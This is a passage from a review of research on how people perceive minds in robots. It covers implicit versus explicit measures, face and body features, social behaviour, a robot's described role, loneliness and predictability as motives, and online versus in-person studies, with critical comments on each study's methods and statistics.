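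Participants responded similarly to the robots and the human, as long as the social cues were similar and easy to interpret. But their performance on the tests was not associated with whether they said the robot had a mind. This is the sharpest disagreement between implicit and explicit results in the literature on robots.

However, a modest link between some of the tests and other measures would have been hard to find, because only about 10 to 20 percent of participants explained an intention in mental terms, and about as many explained a facial expression by an emotional state. People can also recognize a robot's smile as happy without thinking the robot is happy, just as they can with a drawing of a smile.

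Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, argue more broadly that researchers in human-robot interaction should abandon the concept of theory of mind and adopt more inclusive models. If they are right, passing these tests may not show that someone perceives a mind in anything, including a person.

Researchers also analyze how people explain a robot's behavior. De Graaf and Malle (2019) compared people's explanations of robot and human behavior, looking for signs, some of them small, that people had inferred mental states. For example, "it turned back because the door was locked" and "it turned back because it thought the door was locked" give the same reason, but only the second marks it as a belief. Participants used their own words, unlike those in the InStance Test. De Graaf and Malle found that people used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, though not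 equally often.

On Datteri's (2025) reading of Dennett in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, people explain a robot's behavior in the same way whether or not they believe it has mental states. If that is right, no analysis of their explanations could show whether they hold that belief.

### Brain imaging

Brain imaging is a measure that doesn't depend on words. Krach and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they played a game against partners they believed were a computer, a plain robot, a humanoid robot and a person. The brain areas people use to think about mental states were more active the more human-like the partner was.

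Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, tried to replicate and extend such findings with 42 people, who played against a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a computer. They concluded that whether people attributed mental states to a partner depended more on how social it seemed than on how human it looked. Activity in these areas may therefore partly track how social a partner seems.

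Imaging can also detect differences that people can't report. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that the brain's mentalizing network responded differently to text from a chatbot and text from a person, even when participants couldn't tell which was which. But the network may have been responding to differences in style, and the finding has not been shown to apply to robots. A scan also doesn't show which capacity someone perceives. Stronger activity could mean that a player is working out a robot's plan or wondering whether it minds losing.

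### Watching Pepper through a screen

*Mind Perception at Play* (Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues, 2024) combined implicit and explicit evidence of mind perception. Its 160 participants, aged 18 to 73, sat in front of a screen that could switch between clear and opaque. When it cleared, they watched a human actor or Pepper, a humanoid robot, perform a six-second action such as waving, blowing a kiss, jogging or miming a drink. The screen then turned opaque, and they clicked "high" or "low" to rate the performer's agency or, in other blocks, its experience.

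The researchers recorded each answer, how long it took and the path of the mouse. A path that bends toward the option the person doesn't choose suggests hesitation.

| | Answers | Response time | Mouse path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, robot against human | No significant difference | Longer for the robot | No significant difference |
| Experience, robot against human | "High" less often for the robot | Longer for the robot | No significant difference |
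| Agency, communicative actions (such as waving) against others | No significant difference | Longer for communicative actions | More hesitation |
| Experience, communicative actions against others | "High" more often for communicative actions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People's answers and response times often didn't match. Seeing a robot wave and blow kisses made people slower and more hesitant when judging its agency but didn't change their answers. The same gestures changed their answers about its experience without slowing them down.

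The task is only partly implicit, because clicking "low experience" directly answers a question about the robot's mind. Participants also had time to think, since they had six seconds to watch each action and took about two more to answer. The timings and mouse paths are implicit measures, but they show only how hard a question was. A long pause over Pepper could come from someone inclined to say either "high" or "low".

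The agency result seems to conflict with the low ratings in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, but that survey asked about planning and self-control. Participants in Ankara learned that agency meant "the ability to do", and then watched Pepper do the same things as the human actor. They also had to choose between "high" and "low", so they could not say that a robot has a fair amount of agency but less than a person.

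*Investigating Mind Perception in HRI through Real-Time Implicit and Explicit Measurements* (Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen, 2024) describes a further step in which the same participants, after the clicking task, rated both actors from 1 to 7 on 12 sentences, such as "This robot can feel hunger". It presents the design and leaves the comparison of the two sets of answers to later work. Because everyone did the clicking task first, some may have matched their ratings to their earlier answers just to be consistent, which would make the measures appear to agree more than they do.

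### Why the measures disagree

One explanation is that people perceive more mind in a robot than they report. Some people may be unwilling to admit it. Koban and Banks describe an older finding that people treat computers socially and then deny that computers have minds, and suggest that people may realize they have broken a norm by being sociable with a simple machine. Other people may not know how much mind they perceive, because people don't always have accurate access to their own mental processes. If this explanation is right, implicit measures are closer to the truth, and people will admit to perceiving more mind as talking to machines becomes normal.

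The other explanation is that the measures capture different things. Reading a gesture, explaining an action, rating a capacity and deciding whether something has a mind are separate tasks. Someone can interpret a robot's gestures and explain its actions in mental terms and still say, without contradiction, that it has no mind. On this account, neither kind of measure is more accurate, and the lack of association in the 2020 experiment is expected.

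The evidence so far fits the second explanation better. If people were generally embarrassed to say that a robot has a mind, half of Koban and Banks's participants probably would not have said that Ray has one. Unwillingness also doesn't easily explain why explicit measures disagree with one another. For example, people rate Ray low on feeling, but half of them say it has a mind. Unwillingness could still explain some individual cases, and no questionnaire would identify people who can't report what they perceive.

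Koban and Banks suggest having people answer once quickly and again after thinking, which could help decide between the explanations. If people hold back what they perceive, their quick answers should credit the robot with more mind and match the implicit measures more closely. If the measures capture different things, the quick answers should match the implicit measures no better than the considered answers do.

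## Which features of a robot raise or lower mind perception?

Researchers have most often varied how a robot looks, how it behaves and what job it does. Some experiments use ratings of agency and experience, some use a single question about whether the robot has a mind, and some record only whether people take the intentional stance toward it. These measures often give different results, so a change to a robot can raise its score on one and not on another.

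### A face on a screen

In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) changed a robot's face while keeping its body and behavior the same. Thirty people aged 18 to 38 each met a wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, it explained how to put on a blood pressure cuff and announced the result. Its screen showed a different display at each meeting: a realistic man's face, the same face with silver skin and blank holes for eyes, or only the words "healthcare robot". Participants then rated the robot's capacities from 1 to 7. The agency score covered thinking, recognizing emotions and communicating, and the experience score covered feeling pleasure, feeling pain and being conscious.

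Participants attributed more agency and experience to the robot when it had either face than when it had none. They rated the realistic face as more human than the silver one (49 against 39 on a 100-point scale, with 22 for the faceless version), but the two faces did not differ significantly on agency or experience. These results only partly support Broadbent and colleagues' conclusion that people attribute more mind to a robot the more human its face is. However, the difference in experience was fairly close to significance, and 30 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Participants also knew that the researchers were comparing robots, which may have encouraged them to give each version a different rating.

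Broadbent and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who showed people a video of the robot Kaspar either from the front, where it looked human, or from the back, where it looked mechanical. People who saw the front perceived more experience in the robot but not more agency. In the blood pressure study, a face raised both. The choice of questions may explain the difference, because recognizing emotions and communicating count toward agency, and people do both largely with their faces.

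### A slope or a threshold?

In *Seeing Minds in Others*, Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese tested whether perceived mind increases with each small step toward a human appearance or only after a robot passes some threshold. They used software to blend a picture of a mechanical robot head into one of a humanoid head in steps of 10 percent, and then to blend the humanoid head into a human face. In the first experiment, 160 people rated the images on five questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how much of the human face an image contained when the ratings began to rise.

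| Question | Rating of mechanical head | Gain per step before the break | Gain per step after the break | Human share at the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks alive | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 9% |
| Looks like it has a mind | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 18% |
| Would feel pain if it fell | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Likes to hang out with friends | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 28% |
| Would be interesting to talk to | 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 18% |

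In a study by Martini and colleagues, ratings of mind barely changed as images of one robot morphed into another, then rose steeply once the images included some of the human face. They therefore fitted two straight lines that meet where the slope changes. They think people first decide whether a thing could have a mind at all, and that its appearance affects how much mind they see only if the answer is yes.

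The evidence for a sharp break is weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, a smooth curve fitted the average ratings almost as well as two lines (93 against 94 percent of the variance). In the second, 158 people answered 39 questions about 11 of the images, and the two lines fitted clearly better (94 against 86 percent), but the break came at about half human instead of about a quarter. The researchers also warn that the break may come from how they built the images, since they used a second robot as the halfway point between the mechanical head and the human face. Every image past that point is partly a photograph of a person, so the ratings may rise there mostly because people attribute minds to humans.

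The first experiment also suggests that a robot needs a more human face to seem capable of pain than to seem alive. Martini and colleagues report that the breaks did not differ between questions, but their confidence intervals for these two questions do not overlap. In the second experiment, however, the break came at about the same point for all eight groups of questions. Ratings of emotions rose more steeply than ratings of cognitive skills, partly because they started lower. The mechanical head scored about 1.6 for emotions and 2.7 for cognitive skills, and the fitted lines put the human face at about 6.7 for both.

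### Which parts of a robot's appearance matter

Few real robots look like a blend of a machine and a photograph, so studies of existing robots are a better guide for designers. Malle, in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, describes work with Xuan Zhao and Beth Phillips on ABOT, a database of 251 robots. They asked 1,216 people whether the robots had features such as arms, eyes or eyelashes, and 16 features fell into three groups:

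- **Facial features**, such as eyes and a mouth
- **Body parts**, such as arms, hands and legs
- **Surface features**, such as skin, hair and clothing

Together, the three groups predicted 80 percent of the differences in how human the robots looked to a separate set of 144 people.

Another 510 people each rated the mental capacities of one of 24 robots from the database, which ranged from a bare robot arm to lifelike androids. More human-looking robots received higher ratings on all three of Malle's dimensions. Human-likeness correlated .60 with affect, .52 with moral and social cognition, and .49 with reality interaction, so it accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the differences in ratings between robots. With only 24 robots, the true correlation for affect could be anywhere from about .3 to .8, so these results don't show that looks matter more for perceived feelings than for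 the other capacities.

Malle also concludes that people infer particular capacities from particular kinds of features. This is hard to test with existing robots because their features tend to occur together. For example, every robot in his sample with humanlike skin or hair also had a face, so the effect of skin is hard to separate from the effect of a face.

The preprint *Wall-E vs. Terminator* covers the whole database, using ratings from 300 people. Body parts explained differences in perceived agency, especially in combination with facial features. Body parts, faces and surface details all mattered for perceived experience. This may be because a robot needs arms to do things, while skin suggests that it can feel.

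Perceived agency and experience both rose with human-likeness, but experience leveled off at medium levels and agency dipped at around 75 percent. The preprint compares this dip to the uncanny valley, the idea that almost-human robots make people uneasy. A simpler explanation could be that people judge agency partly by a robot's body. In Malle's sample, the two robots that score between 73 and 77 out of 100 for human-likeness are lifelike heads with little or no body, while those that score about 90 or more have full bodies.

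Among existing robots, perceived mind rises unevenly with human-likeness. The threshold in the blended images is probably the point where a face starts to look like a person's.

### Looking human and acting human

Appearance and behavior can affect different measures. In *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, Abubshait and Wiese (2017) showed 63 students two faces on a screen, one 80 percent human and the other 20 percent human. On each trial, a face looked left or right, a letter appeared on one side, and the student identified it as quickly as possible. People usually respond faster when a letter appears where a face has just looked, and the size of this advantage measures how strongly they follow its gaze. For about half of the students, both faces looked toward the side where the letter appeared 80 percent of the time. For the rest, they did so 50 percent of the time, no better than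 chance.

Students followed the gaze of the reliable faces more strongly, with an advantage of 26 milliseconds compared with 15 for the less reliable ones, and how human the face looked made no difference. Appearance did affect their answers to the question "Do you think this agent has a mind?", but reliability had no significant effect. On an eight-point scale, the human-like face averaged 6.2 before the task and the robot-like face 3.1. Afterward, the averages were closer together, at 5.3 and 3.6.

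Abubshait and Wiese suggest that the human-like face lost some of its advantage because its abrupt eye movements did not match its looks. Students had also just watched both faces do the same thing 160 times, which may have made the faces seem more alike. The researchers doubt that their question measures perceived mind, and think the answers mostly reflect how closely each face resembles the faces of beings with minds. Reliability may also be a poor test of whether behavior matters, because people would have good reason to follow even an arrow if it was right 80 percent of the time.

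People explain a robot's actions in mental terms more often after it behaves socially with them, at least on the InStance Test. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes an experiment by Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues in which people watched three short films about animals with the robot iCub. In one version, iCub greeted them, asked their names, kept eye contact and laughed at funny scenes. In the other, it ignored them and beeped. People chose more mental explanations of iCub's actions after watching with the sociable version than before, but not after watching with the beeping one. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports the same pattern in a replication in Singapore, regardless of the participants' nationality.

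Despite the headline, this result is evidence about the intentional stance, not perceived agency or experience. In the earlier pupil study, more human-like eye and head movements made no difference to InStance scores, so the greeting, the conversation or the laughter probably mattered more than subtle movement. The experiment varied all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated. The result fits the brain-imaging study by Jastrzab Binney and colleagues, in which a partner's apparent socialness mattered more than its human-likeness.

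### A robot dog and a gelatin robot

Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, had 160 people each watch one online video and rate the robot in it. Most of the videos showed Boston Dynamics' dog-like Spot or humanoid Atlas. The robot either demonstrated its abilities or tried to carry on with a task while a person kicked or struck it. Viewers credited Spot with more mental capacities overall, although the researchers had expected them to see more mind in Atlas because it looks human. The difference was clearest in ratings of consciousness when nobody was harming the robots.

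Küster and colleagues suggest that abilities are a stronger cue to mind than appearance, since Spot surprises viewers by opening a door. But Spot also looks like a dog, and people readily see minds in dogs, so its shape could explain the result equally well. Jennie, a robotic puppy, had the highest experience rating of any AI system in the 2025 survey. Ladak and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Atlas and the lifelike Sophia got the highest ratings for agency and experience among the machines. To separate shape from skill, researchers would need to film a dog-like robot and a humanoid performing the same action.

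An edible robot provides clearer evidence that behavior can change perceived agency and experience in opposite directions. Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (*Edible agents with perceptible minds*, 2026) made it from gelatin, sugar and apple juice to study how people feel about eating something that seems alive. It has drawn-on eyes and thin arms, and it sways when air flows into it. In one video, it gives a person rational advice in a low male voice. In the other, it responds to a waving hand, an expanding toy and a bell with baby-like sounds of joy, fear and anger. The researchers modeled the first on God or a strict mentor and the second on a baby, because respondents to the 2007 survey had rated God high in agency and low in experience, and babies the reverse.

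In Japan, 1,094 people watched both videos and rated the robot on the 18 capacities from that survey. The adviser scored much higher on agency and the baby-like version much higher on experience, even though the robot's body was the same. The researchers decided in advance to extract two factors. Four capacities that had grouped with experience in 2007 (consciousness, desire, personality and pride) grouped with agency in this study, so its agency score covers more than the ability to plan and act.

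Voice, words and behavior all changed between the videos, so any of them could have caused the difference. In the baby-like video, the person also named the robot's feelings aloud, for instance by asking whether it was surprised, which suggested those feelings to viewers.

### The robot's job

What people think a robot is for affects how much mind they attribute to it, even when they have only read about it. Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, gave 151 people in London written descriptions of four robots. Some read only about the robots' abilities, such as learning movements from a demonstrator. Others also read that the robots could do commercial jobs, such as helping customers in a shop, or social ones, such as keeping lonely people company. Participants rated each robot from 0 to 100 on emotion (experiencing emotions,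 having feelings and being emotional) and cognition (exercising self-control, thinking analytically and being rational). These measures are similar to experience and agency but narrower.

The social robots averaged 26 for emotion, compared with 14 for the commercial ones and 12 for those with no stated job. Cognition averaged between 65 and 69 in all three groups. Because the commercial robots and those with no stated job received similar ratings, Wang and Krumhuber infer that people assume robots do economic work unless told otherwise.

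The social descriptions mentioned company and conversation, which may have hinted that the robots had emotional skills. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the researchers left out these jobs and said only that analysts expected the robot to have social or economic value. The difference in emotion remained, at 27 against 17. A third experiment showed 172 people photographs of robots and also varied how much value each robot supposedly had:

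| Described value | Emotion | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| High social | 36.9 | 60.0 |
| Low social | 26.9 | 60.1 |
| No description (social group) | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| High economic | 24.1 | 59.1 |
| Low economic | 23.0 | 51.3 |
| No description (economic group) | 21.9 | 60.1 |

High social value raised emotion ratings and did not affect cognition ratings. Low economic value lowered cognition ratings and did not affect emotion ratings, perhaps because people assume that an unprofitable machine works poorly. Only this experiment measured how low economic value affects perceived cognition, so that finding is less certain. High social value narrowed the gap between emotion and cognition ratings, but emotion ratings were still much lower.

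In a fourth experiment, 110 people imagined robots receiving an electric shock. They expected the robot with high social value to feel more pain and sadness than the others, a result that is also relevant to moral concern. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites the finding about emotion as evidence that perception of digital minds depends on role and context. Participants learned each robot's role only from a written description, so the result is also an effect of framing.

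### Robots that talk fluently

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, let robots hold open-ended conversations. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) systematically reviews work on these robots, and *AI or Human* (2025) examines how people perceive them. People usually see robots as having moderate agency and little capacity for experience. It is not clear whether fluent speech changes this, but studies of chatbots and of robots with scripted speech give some indication.

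People rate fluent chatbots low on experience. Banks and Li found this with Replika, and Nguyen and colleagues found it with everyday generative AI systems. Fluency alone therefore seems to raise perceived experience very little.

Evidence from robots with bodies is consistent with this. The humanoid Ray, which spoke from a script, scored much lower for affect than for reality interaction. People saw more agency in the gelatin robot when it spoke in sentences and more experience when it babbled. But that study compared sentences with babbling, so it doesn't show that a talking robot seems to feel less than a silent one.

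A language model's replies depend on what the person has just said, so scripted speech can't fully stand in for them. Malle lists contingent action, or behavior that responds to what someone else does, among the cues from which even infants infer agency. This is a reason to expect a language model to raise a robot's perceived agency more than a script would. Perceived experience may depend more on what the robot talks about. A robot that describes being lonely might seem to feel more than one that gives directions just as fluently. Researchers could test this by giving the same robot a fixed script, a language model that states only facts and a language model that expresses feelings, then asking people to rate agency and experience separately.

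## How do framing, motives and live contact change mind perception?

Two people can watch the same robot do the same thing and disagree about how much mind it has. They may differ in what they know about machines, what they want from the robot, or what they have heard about it beforehand. *On seeing human* sets out a major three-factor theory of such differences. It is a theory of anthropomorphism, but researchers usually test it by asking people whether a thing has intentions, emotions or a mind of its own, so most of the results concern mind perception.

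Mind perception depends partly on knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so when they meet something unfamiliar, they tend to reason from what they know about themselves and other people. A face or voice brings that knowledge to mind more easily. People who know how a robot works have something else to reason from, so they rely less on the human comparison.

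The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control what happens around us, and treating a puzzling machine as something with wants is one way to make sense of it. Sociality motivation is the wish for company, and people who lack human company may find a substitute in a pet or gadget that seems to have feelings. Waytz and colleagues, who tested the wish to predict in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, add that a motive has this effect only if the thing can bring a human being to mind. If another idea fits better, people will use that instead, as when an engineer looks for a software fault in a misbehaving robot.

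### The wish for company

Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) reported the original evidence on loneliness in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*. In their first study, chronically lonely people anthropomorphized technological gadgets more than other people did. In two further studies, participants who were made to feel lonely reported stronger belief in supernatural beings such as God, and described their pets as more humanlike. Other unpleasant moods did not have the same effect.

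For machines, this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not induce loneliness in the study of gadgets. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found the same correlation in a larger sample of 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016). They also found that people anthropomorphized less after thinking about a close, supportive relationship, which fits the idea that anthropomorphism makes up for missing company. But attachment anxiety, or worry about rejection by people one is close to, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*.

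A much larger study, *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024), repeated the correlational part of the 2008 work with 885 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. It found little or no sign that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. A sample of that size would usually reveal a correlation as small as .1, so any true link is probably weak.

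The replication also has weaknesses. A reviewer whose comments appear in Chambers (2024), *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, worried that participants' anthropomorphism scores were low. If nearly everyone gives a gadget the lowest rating, any effect of loneliness is hard to detect. The researchers also reused the gadgets from 2008, which may have seemed dated by then, though the reviewer pointed out that critics could equally have objected to new ones. Chambers notes that later attempts to increase anthropomorphism by making people lonely had already given mixed results. Some researchers still present the link as supported, as in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 paper on human-robot interaction.

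The results for robots are also mixed. Jung and Hahn (2023), in *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts*, cite one study in which lonely people anthropomorphized a robot more and another in which they did so less. Jung and Hahn suspected that the robot's appearance might explain the difference, so they showed 137 people, recruited mainly through Korean universities, a 90-second video of a robot responding to a person. Each participant saw either the humanoid NAO, the dog-like AIBO, or a wheeled robot that replied with lights and beeps.

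Loneliness made no significant difference to how much agency viewers saw in any of the robots. For experience, viewers one standard deviation lonelier than average tended to rate NAO about 0.2 standard deviations higher and AIBO about 0.3 lower. The trend for NAO could be due to chance, but the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. The 2008 finding about pets would suggest the opposite pattern, if lonely people think of a robot dog as a kind of pet.

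### The wish to predict

The evidence that people see more mind in things they can't predict is more consistent. Waytz and colleagues first asked students how often their computers malfunctioned. In a group of 49, students whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of .52). In a separate group of 63, such students were more likely to say that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (a correlation of .34).

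Frequent faults might go along with something else, such as knowing little about computers, so the researchers then ran experiments:

| What people judged | What the researchers varied | Average mind rating |
|---|---|---|
| 30 gadgets described in writing (32 people) | Whether the owner controls what the gadget does | 2.02 if not, 1.69 if so (scale of 1 to 7) |
| The robot Asimo, answering yes-or-no questions through a computer (55 people) | Whether it gave equal numbers of yes and no answers | 1.87 if so, 1.57 if mostly yes, 1.26 if mostly no (scale of 1 to 5) |
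| R1, a robot shown on video (63 people) | Whether people had to predict its next action, for money | 2.20 if so, 1.65 if not (scale of 1 to 7) |

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. When its owner presses snooze, the unpredictable version either runs away or jumps on top of them, while the other version does whichever of the two the owner programmed. People found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply giving higher ratings to gadgets they liked. When 23 people rated similar gadgets in a brain scanner, an area associated with thinking about other people's minds was more active for the unpredictable ones.

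The two robot experiments are less convincing. The unpredictable Asimo scored significantly higher than the one that mostly said no, but not significantly higher than the one that mostly said yes. In the R1 experiment, payment and prediction went together, so it's unclear which mattered. People in the paid group also rated R1 slightly higher on qualities such as strength and durability, and their mind ratings did not rise significantly more than those ratings did. They may have watched more closely and judged the robot more generously in every respect. The averages in all three experiments are near the bottom of the scale, so at most the wish to predict moved people from seeing almost no mind to seeing a little.

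The replication by Xiao and colleagues supports this part of the theory, though not the part about loneliness. The less controllable people thought a gadget was, the more they anthropomorphized it.

Waytz and colleagues also tested whether thinking of something as human satisfies the wish to understand it. They showed 42 people videos of a puppy, the robot Kismet, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, and told each person to describe two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. People felt they could better understand and predict the things they had described in human terms, but the researchers did not check whether they could actually predict them. In Thellman and Ziemke's experiments, viewers often got a robot's next move wrong when they assumed it saw the way a human does.

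### Which motive goes with which dimension

These studies averaged questions about intentions with questions about emotions, so they can't show whether a motive affects perceived agency, perceived experience or both. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, separated agency from experience, but they asked about rival countries, not robots.

In the first experiment, 77 Americans imagined working for a government agency that had to either predict what an enemy country would do next or form an alliance with it. They then ranked six mental capacities by importance to the task, with 1 as the most important. People trying to predict ranked agency as more important than people seeking an alliance did (an average of 2.4 versus 3.0) and experience as less important (4.6 versus 4.0). In the second experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between task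 forces that would study the country's capacities. Those trying to predict gave about $66 million to agency, and those seeking an alliance gave about $60 million. A third experiment, on China, showed the same pattern.

In all three experiments, attention to one dimension came at the expense of the other, so people who ranked feelings higher had to rank planning lower, even if they thought planning mattered as much as before. The fourth experiment, on Iran, avoided this by having 218 people rate the country's agency and experience separately. People who had been thinking about how to cooperate with Iran rated its experience somewhat higher than people who had been thinking about how to outsmart it (4.63 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale, on the edge of statistical significance). Both groups rated its agency about the same. So wanting a relationship may lead people to see more feeling, but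 the experiment gives no sign that wanting to predict leads them to see more agency.

If the same holds for robots, someone who wants a companion will pay more attention to whether the robot can feel than someone who only has to work around it. This fits Wang and Krumhuber's finding that a social job raises a robot's ratings for emotion but not for cognition, though they varied the robot's purpose, not the wishes of the person judging it. The country results may also not carry over to robots, because a country consists of people, and nobody doubts that people have feelings.

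### Age and culture

In the three-factor theory, children anthropomorphize more than adults because they know less about nonhumans. Waytz and colleagues explain that young children learn about themselves and other people first, so they reason about animals as if animals were people. They do this less as they learn more.

Age may not affect mind perception among adults. Takahashi and colleagues surveyed 500 Japanese people aged 17 to 75 about an adult friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god. Age was not significantly correlated with either dimension of perceived mind for any of them. The survey included no children, though, and the 2022 review by Thellman and colleagues lists age among the things that affect how people judge robots.

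In Jung and Hahn's study, people who said they knew more about robots attributed slightly more experience to them, although the theory suggests that they should have relied less on comparing robots with humans. One possible reason is that people who like robots read more about them.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that the robot and the supercomputer scored higher for agency than the adult friend. But in the 2007 survey, respondents saw less agency in Kismet than in a five-year-old girl. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do. They point to traditional beliefs that objects can develop minds after long use, and to the memorial ceremonies some people hold for old dolls and scissors.

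This is a hypothesis, because the researchers did not give the same questionnaire to a Western sample. Their respondents also read only the words "communication robot", whereas the earlier respondents read a description of a specific robot, Kismet.

The way they calculated agency could also explain the result. Their agency score is a component from a principal components analysis, and hunger (−.57), pain (−.52) and fear (−.49) load negatively on it. A robot rated as unable to feel hunger therefore gets a higher agency score than a friend rated as able to feel it, if their other ratings are the same. A robot could score higher than a person even if everyone thought the person was better at planning. The researchers' other questionnaire, which used pairs of opposite words, has the same problem, because a target loses points for intelligence if it seems "biological" or "natural".

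### Framing a robot online

Wallkötter and colleagues tested whether framing and social behavior affect mind perception, first in two online studies and then with a robot in the room. In the first online study, 77 people saw a photograph of the robot NAO with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts and presented NAO as a teacher, but one was written to suggest more of a mind. People then rated NAO's mental capacities from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

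The high-mind description raised the average by 0.76 standard deviations. This measure is called Cohen's *d*, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But the description was on the same page as the questions. Someone who has just read that a robot is thoughtful may repeat the text when asked whether it can think, instead of reporting what they see in the robot.

In the second online study, people watched videos of NAO playing the Tower of Hanoi. The sociable NAO, which gestured and looked at the player, averaged 2.39, and the plain version averaged 1.79, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations.

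However, 170 of the 232 people who completed the survey failed an attention check, which left only 62. Researchers often exclude inattentive participants, but here people answered some of the check questions after seeing the first video from their own condition. If the sociable video held the attention of people who would have ignored the plain one, the remaining groups would have contained different kinds of people, which could have created a difference in the ratings of NAO or hidden part of one.

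### The same robot across the table

In the third study, 99 students at Uppsala University in Sweden each read one of the two descriptions, played the game with either the sociable or the plain NAO, and then rated the robot. The table shows the average mind perception score of each group.

| | Plain behavior | Sociable behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Low-mind description | 2.15 | 2.47 |
| High-mind description | 2.48 | 2.54 |

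Neither the description nor the behavior significantly affected mind perception, moral concern and Godspeed scores when the researchers tested these measures together. They tentatively conclude that mind perception is harder to influence in person. A video shows only part of an interaction, whereas someone who plays with a real robot can judge it from many other things, which may outweigh a description or a wave.

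The study was too small to support that conclusion. The high-mind description and the sociable behavior each raised the average score by 0.19 points, or about 0.24 standard deviations (SD = 0.79). An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size would require about 270 people in each of the two groups being compared. This study had about 50 per group, which gave it about a 20 percent chance.

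A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that the effects vanished. The study would almost certainly have detected effects as large as the online estimates, so the in-person effects were probably smaller. But the online estimates are also uncertain. The next table gives approximate 95 percent ranges, calculated from the published effects and group sizes.

| | Online effect | Live effect |
|---|---|---|
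| Description | 0.76 (0.30 to 1.23) | 0.24 (−0.16 to 0.64) |
| Behavior | 0.82 (0.30 to 1.34) | 0.24 (−0.16 to 0.64) |

The ranges overlap, so all three studies are consistent with a true effect of about 0.5 both online and in person. The small online studies may have overestimated the effect.

Two effects also don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. The difference has to be tested directly. Wallkötter and colleagues did this after they saw the results, and neither comparison reached the usual threshold of .05 (*p* = .069 for the description and .107 for the behavior). They call their explanation tentative and recommend a follow-up with more people.

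Even if the effects really were smaller in person, live contact might not be the reason. Online, people read the description while they rated NAO. In the live study, they read it before the game and rated NAO afterward, so they may have forgotten some of it. The online participants also came from a paid survey site, while the live ones were students. Wallkötter and colleagues rule out age, gender and familiarity with technology because none of these was related to mind perception among the students. This is a weak test for age, because most of the students were in their twenties and the people who watched the videos were 39 on average. Still, the Japanese survey suggests that age differences among adults matter little.

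They also considered whether the game had distracted people from the robot. Students who took longer to finish did not give significantly different mind ratings, but playing time is a rough measure of attention.

Three of the four live groups averaged about 2.5, and the group with both the low-mind description and the plain robot averaged less. This might mean that a second sign of a mind adds little to the first. But each group had only about 25 students, and the pattern was not statistically significant.

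All three studies combined agency and experience into a single score, so they can't show which of the two the description or the behavior affected. The online studies used the same kind of score, so the combined score alone doesn't explain why the online effects were larger.

Other experiments have found effects with a robot in the room. In the healthcare robot study by Broadbent and colleagues, people attributed more agency and experience to the robot when its screen showed a face. People also chose more mental explanations of iCub's actions after watching films beside a sociable version of it. In both experiments, researchers compared each person's answers at different times, which makes small effects easier to detect than comparing separate groups of 50.

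Meeting a robot in person may itself raise perceived mind. When Wallkötter and colleagues combined their live and video data, the live robot scored significantly higher than the robot on video, at 2.40 against 2.12. The live robot's score did not differ significantly from the score for the photograph and description. The people in each setting came from different populations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of meeting the robot.

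### After the first meeting

The three-factor theory gives reasons to expect that people who use a robot repeatedly, at home or at work, could see either more or less mind in it over time. As they learn what it does, they have less need to treat it as a person to predict its behavior, and they can reason from what they know about machines. But if they come to enjoy its company, they may see more feeling in it.

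*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eerie robots and trust, describes a 2020 experiment in which students in Sweden played a geography game with a Furhat robot, which has a face that researchers can change, over three sessions. The students' impressions formed within the first two minutes and then stayed stable. The researchers measured general impressions, such as how likeable and competent the robot seemed, so perceived agency and experience might have changed without affecting these scores.

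People do seem to look at a robot less over time. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021), which also reports on three sessions with a social robot, cites earlier findings that people look at a robot less as a conversation goes on, and slightly less with each repeated joint task. If they look away because they can now predict what the robot will do, the theory implies that they should also see less mind in it. If they look away only because its face is no longer new, their opinion of its mind need not change.

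## Do robots that seem to have minds make people uneasy?

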